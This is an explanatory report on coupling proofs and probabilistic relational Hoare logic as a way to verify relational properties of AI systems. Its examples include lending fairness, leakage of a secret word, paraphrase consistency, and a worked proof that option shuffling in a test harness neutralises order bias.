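# Coupling proofs for verifying relational properties of AI systems

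## Comparing two runs by matching their random choices

A coupling proof compares two runs of a program that makes random choices. The person writing the proof chooses how to match the random choices in one run with those in the other, for instance by having both runs use the same coin flips. If runs matched this way always produce suitably related outputs, a conclusion follows about the program in actual use, when each run makes fresh coin flips. Probability theorists invented the technique to study random processes, and computer scientists later turned it into formal rules for checking cryptography and privacy software. It is relevant to AI because many of the assurances people want from AI systems also involve comparing two runs.

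### Claims that no single run can break

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on mortgage applications and claims that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, get the same treatment. An auditor cannot tell from one denial whether this claim is true, because even if the denial is harsh or badly reasoned, the other applicant may have received the same one.

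Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, therefore compared paired versions of the same application. They took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and gave each to four small open models twice, once as recorded and once with two neighbourhood fields (the minority share of the population, and local income relative to the metropolitan area) taken from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same area. Everything about the applicant stayed the same. In the worst case, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods, but only 34.0% of the same applications with the White neighbourhood's figures. The income field also changed, but the researchers matched it to within 10%, so income is unlikely to explain a gap that size.

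Comparing a pair of runs can also mislead if the runs differ in something other than the attribute being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list about as strongly as they responded to any demographic difference.

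An agent that holds a secret may be required to leave no trace of it in what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word appeared in none of the stories. Yet when a reader model saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret, it chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single story about an old man climbing a lighthouse stair does not reveal a leak, since a model with no secret could have written it. The secret leaks through how the stories change when the secret changes. Telling the models to avoid the theme altogether did not help much. Most then wrote stories so far from the secret that the reader scored well below 50%, so reversing its answers would identify the correct story more often than not.

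The same difficulty arises when a question is worded in two ways. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave paraphrased factual and mathematical questions to 13 models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families. Average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less, but the same model gave conflicting answers within up to 47% of the paraphrase sets. Finding these conflicts requires comparing a model's answers to at least two wordings, whereas an error can be found from a single answer.

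Each of these claims is a *relational property*, meaning that it compares two runs of a system and can't be checked on one run alone. Such claims belong to a wider class that Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named hyperproperties, in a paper of that title. They contrasted hyperproperties with rules like "never write to the network after reading a file", which each run passes or fails by itself. Their central example of a hyperproperty is non-interference, which requires that hidden input has no effect on what a given observer sees, so whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in its other runs.

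A claim is a *2-safety* property if two finite runs are enough to refute it. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) treat the fairness of a neural network this way in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. Their counterexample is a pair of inputs, close in every respect except a sensitive attribute, that the network puts in different classes. The usual way to check such a claim is to make two copies of the system and treat them as one larger system. *CertiFair* (2022) does this by combining two copies of a neural network into a single product network. A claim about pairs of inputs to the original network then becomes a claim about single inputs to the product, which standard verification tools can check.

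### When the system draws random numbers

That recipe assumes that the same input always gives the same output. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers, and a difference between two runs is not a counterexample. Agarwal et al. and Faghih et al. avoided the problem by turning off the randomness.

With the randomness on, the claim has to be about *output distributions*. An output distribution gives the probability of each output the system can produce on some input. Clarkson and Schneider's definition of non-interference for random systems requires that if two starting states look alike to an observer, everything the observer might see has the same probability from both. Ordinary logics for random systems can describe only one run at a time, and *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduced a logic that can express such comparisons.

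An example adapted from Clarkson and Schneider shows why the probabilities matter. A system holds a secret bit and picks one of three actions with equal probability: output 0, output 1, or output the secret. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so knowing which outputs are possible doesn't reveal it. But the system outputs 1 with probability 2/3 when the secret is 1, and with probability 1/3 when the secret is 0. Anyone who runs it a few dozen times will have a good idea of the secret.

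### What a coupling is

Call the two runs A and B. A *coupling* of them is any joint distribution μ over pairs of outputs (a, b) whose marginals are the output distributions of the two runs. That is, summing μ(a, b) over all b gives the probability that run A outputs a, and summing over all a gives the probability that run B outputs b.

A proof can connect the random choices of two runs even when the runs themselves are unconnected. Barthe and Hsu (2020) explain why this is legitimate in *Probabilistic Couplings from Program Logics*, the standard introduction to the subject. A relational property compares two separate runs and assumes nothing about how their random draws are related. Whether the property holds doesn't depend on that relationship, so a proof can use whichever connection makes the argument easiest.

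Suppose a lending system that makes some random choices evaluates two similar loan applicants, approving one with probability 0.6 in run A and the other with probability 0.5 in run B. If the runs draw their random numbers independently, both approve with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and both deny with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so they agree only half the time.

Now let both runs share a single random number, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Run A approves when the number is below 0.6, run B when it is below 0.5. Each applicant still has the same chance of approval as before, and the joint table is:

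| | Run B approves | Run B denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A approves** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Run A denies** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The runs now agree 90% of the time. They part only when the shared number falls between 0.5 and 0.6.

No coupling makes the two runs agree more often than a shared number does. The row and column totals are fixed, so the top-left cell, the probability x that both runs approve, determines the other three. The runs agree with probability 2x − 0.1. Run B approves only half the time, so x is at most 0.5 and the probability of agreement is at most 0.9. Levin's *Coupling* gives the general formulas for approval probabilities p and q. Independent draws disagree with probability p + q − 2pq, and a shared number reduces this to |p − q|, the lowest possible value.

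Agarwal and colleagues sort their paired decisions into a four-cell table that looks like the one above, but their table counts applications, each decided without randomness. The table above gives probabilities for one pair of applicants, and those probabilities come from the system's random choices.

### Total variation distance and the coupling inequality

The gap of 0.1 in the example is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. This is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, where an event is any set of outputs. With only "approve" and "deny" as outputs, the largest difference is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. For longer lists of outputs, it is easier to sum the absolute difference in probability for each output and halve the total.

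Under any coupling, the probability that the two outputs differ is at least the total variation distance. This bound is called the *coupling inequality*. To prove it, let (a, b) be a pair drawn from the coupling and let E be any event. Because a and b each follow the real output distribution of their run, the difference between the two runs' probabilities of E equals P(a in E) − P(b in E). When a = b, either both outputs are in E or neither is, so those cases cancel. Only pairs with a ≠ b can contribute to the difference, so it is at most P(a ≠ b). This holds for every event, including the one with the largest difference, and that largest difference is the total variation distance.

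Every coupling therefore gives a valid upper bound on the distance between the two runs. Some bounds are poor. In the loan example, the independent coupling only shows that the distance is at most 0.5. But there is always a coupling, called a *maximal coupling*, that gives the exact distance. It sets the probability that both runs produce a given output to the smaller of that output's two probabilities, then pairs up the probability left over. In the loan example, the smaller probabilities are 0.5 for approval and 0.4 for denial, which add up to the 0.9 in the table.

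The same method works for the system with the secret bit. We compare a run where the secret is 0 with a run where it is 1, and have both runs pick the same one of the three actions. If they output a fixed 0 or a fixed 1, they agree. They differ only if they output the secret, which happens with probability 1/3, so the distance is at most 1/3. It is exactly 1/3 because the probability of outputting 1 is 1/3 when the secret is 0 and 2/3 when it is 1. Matching the random choice inside the system gives the upper bound without writing out the joint table.

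Frequent disagreement between independent runs of a system is not evidence that their output distributions differ. Independent flips of two fair coins, for example, disagree half the time even though the coins have identical distributions.

### One coupling in place of every event

The *output relation* is the condition that paired outputs must satisfy. It can be equality, but equality is often too strict. A lender might accept risk scores that differ by at most one point for two similar applicants, and a reworded question may get a reworded answer.

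Suppose run A gives a risk score of 3 or 4 with equal probability, and run B gives 4 or 5 with equal probability. The total variation distance is large, at 0.5, but pairing 3 with 4 and 4 with 5 keeps the scores within one point of each other.

What does such a pairing prove about the two distributions? The answer is a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965. Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic*, state a version that permits a small failure probability ε. Let R be the output relation. For an event E, let R(E) be the set of all outputs of run B that R allows alongside at least one output in E. Then these two statements are equivalent:

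1. Some coupling of the two output distributions violates R with probability at most ε.
2. For every event E, the probability of E in run A is at most the probability of R(E) in run B, plus ε.

If R is equality, R(E) is simply E, and the second statement amounts to a total variation distance of at most ε.

Statement 2 is what people usually want to know, but checking it directly is infeasible because it requires checking every event. A system with only 30 possible outputs already has more than a billion events, and a system that writes paragraphs has far more possible outputs. Statement 1 requires only one coupling. For any pair drawn from that coupling, if run A's output is in E, then run B's output is in R(E), unless the pair is one of the failures, which have total probability at most ε. This argument works for any E, so the one coupling covers all the events at once.

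The other direction is more surprising. Whenever the inequality holds for every event, a suitable coupling exists, so requiring a coupling rules out no true claim. Barthe and Hsu point out that for discrete outputs this follows from a standard theorem about flows in networks. We can picture each output of run A as a tank holding that output's probability, with pipes to tanks for the outputs of run B that R allows. Each of run B's tanks has room for its own output's probability. A coupling is a way of moving the contents across. All but ε can go through unless some group of run A's tanks holds over ε more than the tanks connected to it can take, and such a group is exactly an event that breaks the inequality. One such event is therefore enough to refute the claim. In the secret-word experiment, it could be the set of stories that the reader would attribute to "violin".

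Strassen's theorem guarantees that a coupling exists but gives no method for finding one. For a program, the practical method is to step through both runs together and choose a coupling each time they draw a random value. Making the draws equal is not always the best choice. *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two walkers on a line who start an even number of steps apart and move left or right by coin flip. If they share their flips, they stay the same distance apart. If one instead mirrors the other until they meet, and they share flips afterwards, their final positions differ only if they have not yet met. The probability that they have not met shrinks as the walk gets longer, and by the coupling inequality it bounds the distance between the two distributions of final positions.

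### A short history

Kalashnikov's *Book review* of a 1992 textbook on coupling traces the idea to the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, who worked in the 1930s. Climenhaga (2013), in *Markov chains and mixing times (part 3)*, describes the Doeblin coupling as running two copies of a random process from different starts until they meet. Hsu (2017), in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, recounts that in 2009 Gilles Barthe, Benjamin Grégoire and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin proposed pRHL (probabilistic relational Hoare logic), a set of rules for comparing two programs, to check proofs of cryptographic security. A 2012 extension, apRHL, uses a relaxed kind of coupling to cover differential privacy, the guarantee that one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Barthe and colleagues recognised only in 2015 that every proof in pRHL was already a coupling proof.

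## Stating the property: which pairs, which outputs, how much difference

A claim such as "similar applicants get the same treatment" is too vague to prove. Someone has to settle which applicants count as similar, what counts as the same treatment, and what exactly the lender is running. pRHL collects the answers in a formula called a *judgment*, which Hsu writes as

c₁ ~ c₂ : Φ ⟹ Ψ

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two programs, Φ is the input relation and Ψ is the output relation. The tags ⟨1⟩ and ⟨2⟩ show which run a variable belongs to, so decision⟨1⟩ = decision⟨2⟩ means both runs produce the same decision. The judgment is valid if, for every pair of inputs satisfying Φ, some coupling of the two output distributions produces only pairs satisfying Ψ. When Ψ is equality, such a coupling exists exactly when the two distributions are identical.

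The two programs can differ, for instance when a developer compares a system before and after an update. The three claims that opened this report each run one program twice:

| Informal claim | Program | Input relation Φ | Output relation Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race does not affect the decision | Lending system | Applications agree in every field except race | decision⟨1⟩ = decision⟨2⟩ |
| The story gives away nothing about the secret | Agent | request⟨1⟩ = request⟨2⟩, secrets may differ | story⟨1⟩ = story⟨2⟩ |
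| Rewording a question does not change the answer | Chatbot | question⟨1⟩ is a paraphrase of question⟨2⟩ | answer⟨1⟩ = answer⟨2⟩ |

### What counts as the system

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model system as a black box that maps a prompt to a response. A deployed product usually has parts besides the model, such as a template that wraps the user's text, tools that fetch data, and a sampler that picks each word using the model's probabilities. A claim can therefore be true of the product or the model but false of the other.

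The previous section described an order effect, in which models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list. Suppose a product asks such a model to choose between two candidates, and its maker claims that swapping them in the input file does not change either one's chances. The claim is false for the model alone. But if the product first shuffles the candidates with a fair coin flip, the claim is exactly true, however biased the model is. We can prove this by matching each coin flip in run A with the opposite flip in run B, so that the model receives the same prompt in both runs.

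The reverse can happen when a lender shows that a model ignores the race field, but a tool looks up the applicant's address and adds the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents to the prompt.

### Which pairs, and which part of the output

The standard name for the input relation in differential privacy is *adjacency*. *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic* (Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic that works with any adjacency relation, and mentions a common choice in which two databases are adjacent if they differ in one row. For the claims in the table, someone must decide which applicants are similar, which data is secret and which wordings are paraphrases.

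A judgment covers every pair that satisfies Φ, including pairs nobody thought of. Chaudhary and colleagues consider this too strict for language models, because some prompts will always cause failures. They instead use a random sample to certify how often a system behaves well on a chosen distribution of prompts. This is a weaker claim, because a system that treats both prompts alike in 99% of randomly drawn pairs may still fail every time for a user whose prompts all come from the other 1%.

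The compared output should include everything the observer sees. In the secret-word experiment, a claim that covered only whether the word appeared would have held, even though the stories still leaked it. But for a reworded question, comparing full replies is too strict because their phrasing will nearly always differ, so it makes more sense to extract the answers and compare those.

### Four strengths of claim

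Write P_A(E) and P_B(E) for the probability of an event E in the two runs.

| Strength | Condition | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distributions | P_A(E) = P_B(E) for every E | No number of outputs gives a clue to which input produced them |
| Equal except with probability δ | P_A(E) and P_B(E) differ by at most δ for every E | Someone who sees one output and guesses which of two equally likely inputs produced it is right with probability at most (1 + δ)/2 |
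| Equal up to a factor e^ε | P_A(E) ≤ e^ε · P_B(E) for every E, and the same with A and B swapped | One output changes the odds between the two inputs by at most a factor e^ε |
| Expected distance at most c | Some coupling keeps the average distance between paired outputs at or below c | Average scores differ by at most c |

A pRHL judgment with equality as its output relation expresses the first of these. apRHL attaches ε and δ to the ~ sign. eRHL, the logic of Avanzini and colleagues, replaces Φ and Ψ with numbers, and one form of judgment can express all four.

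"Equal except with probability δ" bounds the total variation distance, but this offers little protection against rare disasters. For example, a support agent might print a customer's password in one conversation out of a thousand if the password is in its records, and never otherwise. The distance is only 0.001. A multiplicative bound, P_A(E) ≤ e^ε · P_B(E), would rule out this leak because no value of ε satisfies 0.001 ≤ e^ε × 0. As *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) explains, a multiplicative bound forces even very unlikely events to keep nearly the same probability. The usual compromise is P_A(E) ≤ e^ε · P_B(E) + δ, but δ has to be tiny, since a δ of 0.001 would allow the leak again.

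Avanzini and colleagues work through a survey method called randomised response. Each person flips a coin and, depending on the result, either answers truthfully or gives a random yes or no. The probability of saying yes is 3/4 for someone whose true answer is yes and 1/4 for someone whose true answer is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

A bound on ε implies a bound on total variation distance, which *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) gives as tanh(ε/2) = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For the survey, this is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1/2, which equals the gap between 3/4 and 1/4. When δ is included, *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the bound as 1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the distance is at most 0.05. At ε = 5, it can reach 0.987, so an observer could identify the input correctly 99% of the time.

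The password example shows that the conversion does not work in reverse, since a small total variation distance does not guarantee any ε on its own. It does fit the combined form, because, as Ghazi and Issa (2023) note in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, a distance of at most η is equivalent to ε = 0 with δ = η.

Expected distance is useful for scores and other outputs where small differences are acceptable. The earlier pair of risk scores (3 or 4 in run A, 4 or 5 in run B) has an expected distance of 1 point, despite a total variation distance of 0.5. But two runs can have a small expected distance and still lead to opposite decisions. If run A always gives 0.499, run B always gives 0.501 and the cutoff is 0.5, the expected distance is 0.002, but only one of the two applicants ever passes.

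We can convert between total variation distance and expected distance if we know how far apart outputs can be. If no two outputs are more than D apart, a total variation distance of δ gives an expected distance of at most δD, because under a maximal coupling the outputs differ with probability δ, and then by at most D. If different outputs are always at least m apart, an expected distance of c gives a total variation distance of at most c/m. For whole-number scores from 0 to 100, a total variation distance of 0.02 means an expected distance of at most 2 points, and an expected distance of 0.02 points means a total variation distance of at most 0.02. If the distributions are equal, every other claim in the table holds with δ, ε and c all zero.

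### Combining claims

**Further processing.** Anything computed from the output alone differs between the runs by no more than the output does. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) points out that this holds even if the later step makes random choices. To prove this by coupling, we give the later step the same random choices in both runs whenever the paired outputs are equal, so its results are equal too.

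Suppose the lender approves two applicants with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and a reviewer then overturns 20% of denials at random. The approval probabilities become 0.68 and 0.60, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.08. The rule no longer applies if the reviewer also reads the applications, because the review then depends directly on the input as well as on the lender's decision. The rule also doesn't cover expected distance in general, since a cutoff can turn a distance of 0.002 into opposite decisions.

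**Repeated use.** If one step satisfies a claim with ε₁ and δ₁ and the next with ε₂ and δ₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂, even when the second step uses the first one's output. Ten answers, each at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, together satisfy it with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so the factor e^ε grows from 1.11 to 2.72. Over many steps, adding the values gives a looser bound than necessary. Hsu proves an *advanced composition* theorem that gives a smaller ε at a slightly larger δ, provided the input relation is symmetric. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1, addition gives ε = 10, while the theorem gives about 6.3 with an extra 10⁻⁶ of δ.

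When the claim is only about total variation distance, Ghazi and Issa's bound for k outputs is 1 − (1 − η)^k. With η = 0.1 and k = 10, a coupling can make each pair of outputs agree with probability 0.9. All ten pairs then agree with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the distance is at most about 0.65.

The same formula gives a lower bound on the secret-word leak. In its best result, the reader model picked the right one of two stories 79% of the time, which requires a distance of at least 2 × 0.79 − 1 = 0.58 between the two possible orders of the stories. Two outputs can produce that distance only if 1 − (1 − η)² ≥ 0.58, which means η ≥ 0.35. So if the 79% is not due to sampling chance, some inputs led to story distributions at least 0.35 apart.

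**Chains of small changes.** If one small change to the input costs ε, then k changes cost kε, as *Analytic Theory to Differential Privacy* (2017) states for databases. With ε = 0.1 per record, two databases that differ in 20 records can give outputs whose probabilities differ by a factor of e² = 7.4. *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) extends the rule to claims with a δ, which grows faster than k. Two steps give

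P₀(E) ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · P₂(E) + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · P₂(E) + (1 + e^ε)δ

and after 20 steps at ε = 0.1 the original δ has grown about 61-fold. Every input along the way must be one the claim covers. Replacing a person's record, for example, takes two steps if the claim covers only adding or removing one.

### How specifications go wrong

A valid judgment can be useless, because if no pair of inputs satisfies Φ, the judgment is valid whatever the system does. Suppose a lender restricts Φ to real applications with the same address but different neighbourhood figures. No such pair exists, because the address determines the figures. Finding two real inputs that satisfy Φ rules this problem out. It is harder to notice when some pairs satisfy Φ but the relation is too narrow. A lender could prove that changing the applicant's name makes no difference, and its system could still have the gap that Agarwal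 and colleagues found when they changed the neighbourhood.

The output relation can also be too weak. Hsu notes that any two distributions satisfy the relation that allows every pair, because sampling from them independently is a valid coupling. Haselwarter and colleagues point out that a bound with δ = 1 also always holds, because no probability exceeds 1.

Such mistakes are common when language models write specifications, at least for single runs. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of coding tasks, but only 1.9% of those had an output condition that referred to the separate specification. That figure may understate how many had meaningful conditions, since a condition can be meaningful without such a reference, but 94.7%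 had no output condition at all. The example in the prompt had none either, so this result reflects the pipeline more than the model's ability. An output condition can also be too weak to be useful. In one illustration, a program meant to find the largest number in a list only had to return a non-negative number, so it could return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes how to check for this by giving the verifier a deliberately wrong result and seeing whether the specification rules it out. For a relational claim, the wrong result would be a forbidden pair of outputs, such as one approval and one denial.

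Exact equality, by contrast, can be too strict. A language model computes its probabilities from the whole prompt, so two different prompts will almost never give exactly the same distribution. Equality is realistic only if the surrounding system makes the prompts identical, for instance by deleting the race field before calling the model. Chaining makes equality stricter still. If applicants whose incomes differ by $1,000 must have exactly the same chance of approval, then so must applicants earning $20,000 and $200,000, because 180 such steps connect them, and income can't affect the decision at all. A system that ignores its input, such as one that approves everyone, would pass, so a relational claim needs a separate check that the decisions are good.

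Claims about group statistics differ from claims about pairs of individuals. Dwork and colleagues show that equal approval rates can coexist with blatant unfairness to individuals. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants have the same distribution of creditworthiness, and a lender approves the 50 most creditworthy in one group and the 50 least creditworthy in the other. The approval rates are equal, but equally creditworthy applicants from the two groups get opposite decisions. Conversely, a lender who looks only at income treats any two people with the same income alike, but can approve the groups at different rates if their incomes differ.

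Even when an auditor tests matched pairs, equal approval rates don't show that the decision stayed the same within each pair. If changing the neighbourhood turns ten denials into approvals and ten approvals into denials, the approval rate stays the same, although twenty applicants get a different decision.

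## Proving that two runs give exactly the same distribution

The order of the options can change how a language model answers a multiple-choice question. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, by putting the correct answer in the same position for every question. Moving it from A to B lowered the score of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, by 56.9 points in one setting. GPT-5.2's scores for the best and worst positions differed by 2 to 8 points in English, depending on the prompt, and by up to 20.8 points in Chinese. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.

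A test harness is the program that puts questions to a model and records its answers. Many harnesses shuffle the options in a multiple-choice question before asking it. Suppose the maker of one claims that the order of the options in the question file has no effect on the answer because of this shuffle. The claim extends the earlier example of two shuffled candidates to four options, and it can be proved in pRHL from the harness's code.

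### The program and the claim

The harness has five lines:

```
1  s      ←$ Shuffles
2  shown  ←  arrange(opts, s)
3  prompt ←  layout(question, shown)
4  reply  ←  Model(prompt)
5  answer ←  lookup(reply, shown)
```

Line 1 draws one of the 24 possible shuffles, each with probability 1/24 (the sign ←$ marks a random draw). A shuffle is a list of four positions. If s = (2, 3, 1, 4), the harness shows the file's second option first, then the third, first and fourth. Line 5 finds the letter in the model's reply and returns the text of the option shown beside that letter.

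The claim is the judgment

harness ~ harness : question⟨1⟩ = question⟨2⟩ and opts⟨2⟩ is a reordering of opts⟨1⟩ ⟹ answer⟨1⟩ = answer⟨2⟩

To prove it, we start from the output relation and go backwards, finding for each line a condition that is sufficient beforehand.

### Working back to the random draw

Line 5 is an ordinary assignment. By the *assignment rule*, a relation holds after an assignment if it holds beforehand with the assigned expressions in place of the variables. So the answers are equal after line 5 if lookup(reply⟨1⟩, shown⟨1⟩) = lookup(reply⟨2⟩, shown⟨2⟩) before it. This condition holds if the two replies are equal and the two displayed lists are equal, because lookup gives the same result on the same arguments. The *weakening rule* allows us to replace the condition with this stronger one. It lets a proof assume more about the inputs than it needs, or conclude less about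 the outputs than it has shown.

This condition becomes the output relation for lines 1 to 4. The *sequence rule* allows this. It joins a judgment about the first part of two programs to a judgment about the rest, provided the first ends with the relation that the second starts from. The rule works because we can draw a pair of intermediate states from the first coupling, then continue from that pair using the second.

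Line 4 calls the model, whose code isn't available to the proof. Cryptographers face the same problem with attackers, whose programs they can't know in advance. EasyCrypt, a program that checks pRHL proofs, represents an attacker as a module with unknown code, and the proof has to work whatever that code is. Avanzini and colleagues give a rule for such calls in eRHL, and the harness needs only its simplest case. If both runs call the same procedure with equal arguments, and everything else the procedure can read is also equal, we may take the results to be equal. Anything the procedure can change is also equal afterwards, and facts about variables it can't change remain true.

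This *black-box call rule* works because the same procedure, started in the same situation, has the same output distribution in both runs. We can therefore pair each possible reply with itself, even if the model picks its words at random. If the model can use tools, we must also prove that each tool preserves the equalities, so that equal requests get equal results.

So line 4 requires equal prompts, and the displayed lists must already be equal because line 5 uses them again. Line 3 gives equal prompts if the questions and displayed lists are equal. The questions are equal by assumption. By the assignment rule again, what remains to be shown before line 2 is

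arrange(opts⟨1⟩, s⟨1⟩) = arrange(opts⟨2⟩, s⟨2⟩)

In other words, we need to match the shuffles so that both runs show the same list.

### The sampling rule

Suppose run A draws x from a distribution d₁ and run B draws x from d₂. To use the *sampling rule*, we choose a function f that pairs each value run A can draw with exactly one value run B can draw, leaving none over. Such a function is a *bijection*. It must preserve probability, a condition that Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2017), in *Proving uniformity and independence by self-composition and coupling*, write as

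d₁(v) = d₂(f(v)) for every v

We then show that the relation we want holds for every matched pair, where run A's value is v and run B's is f(v). The rule then lets us conclude that the relation holds after the two draws.

The function f defines a coupling in which each pair (v, f(v)) has probability d₁(v) and all other pairs have probability zero. The first marginal is d₁ by construction, and the second is d₂ because f preserves probability.

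When all values are equally likely, any bijection works. For a fair coin, we can match heads with heads or heads with tails. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, matching heads with tails would pair a probability of 0.6 with one of 0.4, so we have to match each side with itself. EasyCrypt's *Tactic: rnd*, the manual page for this rule, says a user has to prove that f is a bijection between values of equal probability and that the relation holds for every matched pair. The other rules and the input and output relations don't mention probabilities, so everything outside the random draws is ordinary reasoning about two programs.

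For the harness, take a question about the largest planet, with the options in these orders:

| Position in file | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mars | Jupiter |
| 2 | Venus | Mars |
| 3 | Jupiter | Saturn |
| 4 | Saturn | Venus |

Let t(j) be the position in run B's file of the option at position j in run A's file. Mars moves from position 1 to position 2, so t(1) = 2, and likewise t(2) = 4, t(3) = 1 and t(4) = 3. We match each shuffle s in run A with the shuffle f(s) in run B, obtained by applying t to each entry of s. If run A draws (2, 3, 1, 4), run B gets (4, 1, 2, 3), and both runs show the options in the order Venus, Jupiter, Mars, Saturn.

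For every shuffle s, the two runs show the same option in each place. In place k, run A shows the option at position s(k) of its file, and run B shows the option at position t(s(k)) of its own file, which is the same option by the definition of t. The function f is a bijection because undoing t recovers s, and it preserves probability because all 24 shuffles are equally likely.

The function depends on how the two files differ, and they can differ in 24 ways. The *case rule* lets a proof split the input relation into cases and use a different matching in each. This completes the proof that the harness's answer has the same distribution whatever the order of the options in the file.

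### What the proof does not need, and what it does not give

The proof assumes nothing about the model's weights, training or accuracy, so it applies to Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5.2 and future models, even when the harness reaches the model through a service that returns only text. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes reordering as the only workable remedy for order bias in that situation, because the main alternative, calibration, requires the model's probabilities for each option, which commercial services rarely provide.

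The proof doesn't show that the model is unbiased, since even a model that always answers "A" satisfies our judgment. *GYROval* cites a study in which 43 models favoured "A" even with the options in random order. The score of a single test can still depend on luck, because each actual run draws its own shuffle.

We can use the same technique to show that this useless model returns each option with probability 1/4. We compare two runs on the same file and match each shuffle in run A with the same shuffle in run B, but with Mars and Venus swapped. Run A then returns Mars exactly when run B returns Venus, so the two answers are equally likely. The same argument works for any other two options. Barthe and colleagues use this method to prove that a program's output is uniformly distributed, which is a property of one program rather than a relation between two.

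### Changes that break the proof

Suppose the harness labels each displayed option with its original number in the file. The proof then fails at line 3, because the same displayed list comes with different numbers in the two runs and the prompts are no longer equal. The claim itself can now be false too. If the file always lists the correct answer first, a model can get every question right by choosing the lowest-numbered option, and its answers will change when someone reorders the options in the file.

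The original order can also leak without appearing in the prompt. If the model is an agent that can open files and the question file is on the same machine, it can read something that differs between the runs. This violates the second condition of the black-box call rule even though the prompts are equal.

If the model keeps a memory of earlier conversations, the input relation must require that memory to be the same at the start of both runs. The harness can then send a series of questions in one session, because each call receives equal prompts and leaves equal memories for the next. But if an auditor tests one order on Monday and the other on Tuesday, using the same account, the judgment doesn't cover this pair of runs. The second run starts with a memory of the first, so the model might repeat the letter it gave on Monday.

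Other mistakes affect line 1. Developers often fix the random number generator's seed so they can repeat a test exactly. The harness then uses the same shuffle every time, which leaves no random draw to match. With s fixed at (2, 3, 1, 4), run A shows Venus first and run B shows Mars first.

A faulty shuffle can also make some orders more likely than others. One well-known mistake is to go through the four positions and swap each with a position chosen at random from all four. The choices can be made in 4⁴ = 256 equally likely ways, and 256 is not a multiple of 24, so the 24 orders can't all be equally likely. The function f is still a bijection, but for some pairs of files it no longer preserves probability.

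A simpler design draws one of four rotations, which still puts each option in each position a quarter of the time. The proof then works only if one file's order is a rotation of the other's. If the files differ by swapping the first two options, runs A and B have no possible lists in common.

### Branches, loops and steps in only one run

Real harnesses also have to deal with replies that name no option. Suppose ours asks again until it gets a usable reply:

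```
while reply names no option:
    reply ← Model(prompt)
```

The *loop rule* requires an invariant, which is a relation that holds before the loop and after each pass. The invariant must also guarantee that both runs make the same decision about whether to continue. Here, the invariant can be that the two runs have equal prompts, displayed lists and replies. Equal replies are either both usable or both unusable, so the runs make the same decision, and another call with equal prompts gives equal replies.

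Two independent runs of this harness would often retry different numbers of times, but, as Hsu explains, their retry decisions only have to agree under the coupling. A proof can therefore assume that the two runs go through each iteration of the loop together.

The *branching rule* is similar. If both runs must take the same branch of an if-statement, it is enough to prove the output relation once for each branch. Suppose the harness records "no answer" when a reply is unusable instead of asking again. Equal replies take both runs down the same branch, so the proof succeeds. But if the harness adds a hint to the prompt whenever the file lists the correct option first, one run can get the hint while the other does not, so the rule does not apply.

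For cases like this, pRHL has *one-sided* rules, which handle a step in one run while the other does nothing. They let us compare the branch that adds a hint to the branch that doesn't. In this example, the comparison only confirms the problem, because the prompts differ.

One-sided rules are more useful for comparing two versions of a program. Suppose a new version of the harness draws a random session number and writes it to a log. The old version has no draw to match with it, so the rule requires the relation to hold for every session number the new version might draw. The relation holds as long as the number stays out of the prompt.

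A one-sided loop must also end with probability 1. The other run does nothing, so it always finishes, and two distributions can be coupled only if their total probabilities are equal. The retry loop above doesn't meet this requirement, because a model might never give a usable reply. When both runs contain the loop, the two-sided rule doesn't require it to end, since matched runs either both finish or both continue forever.

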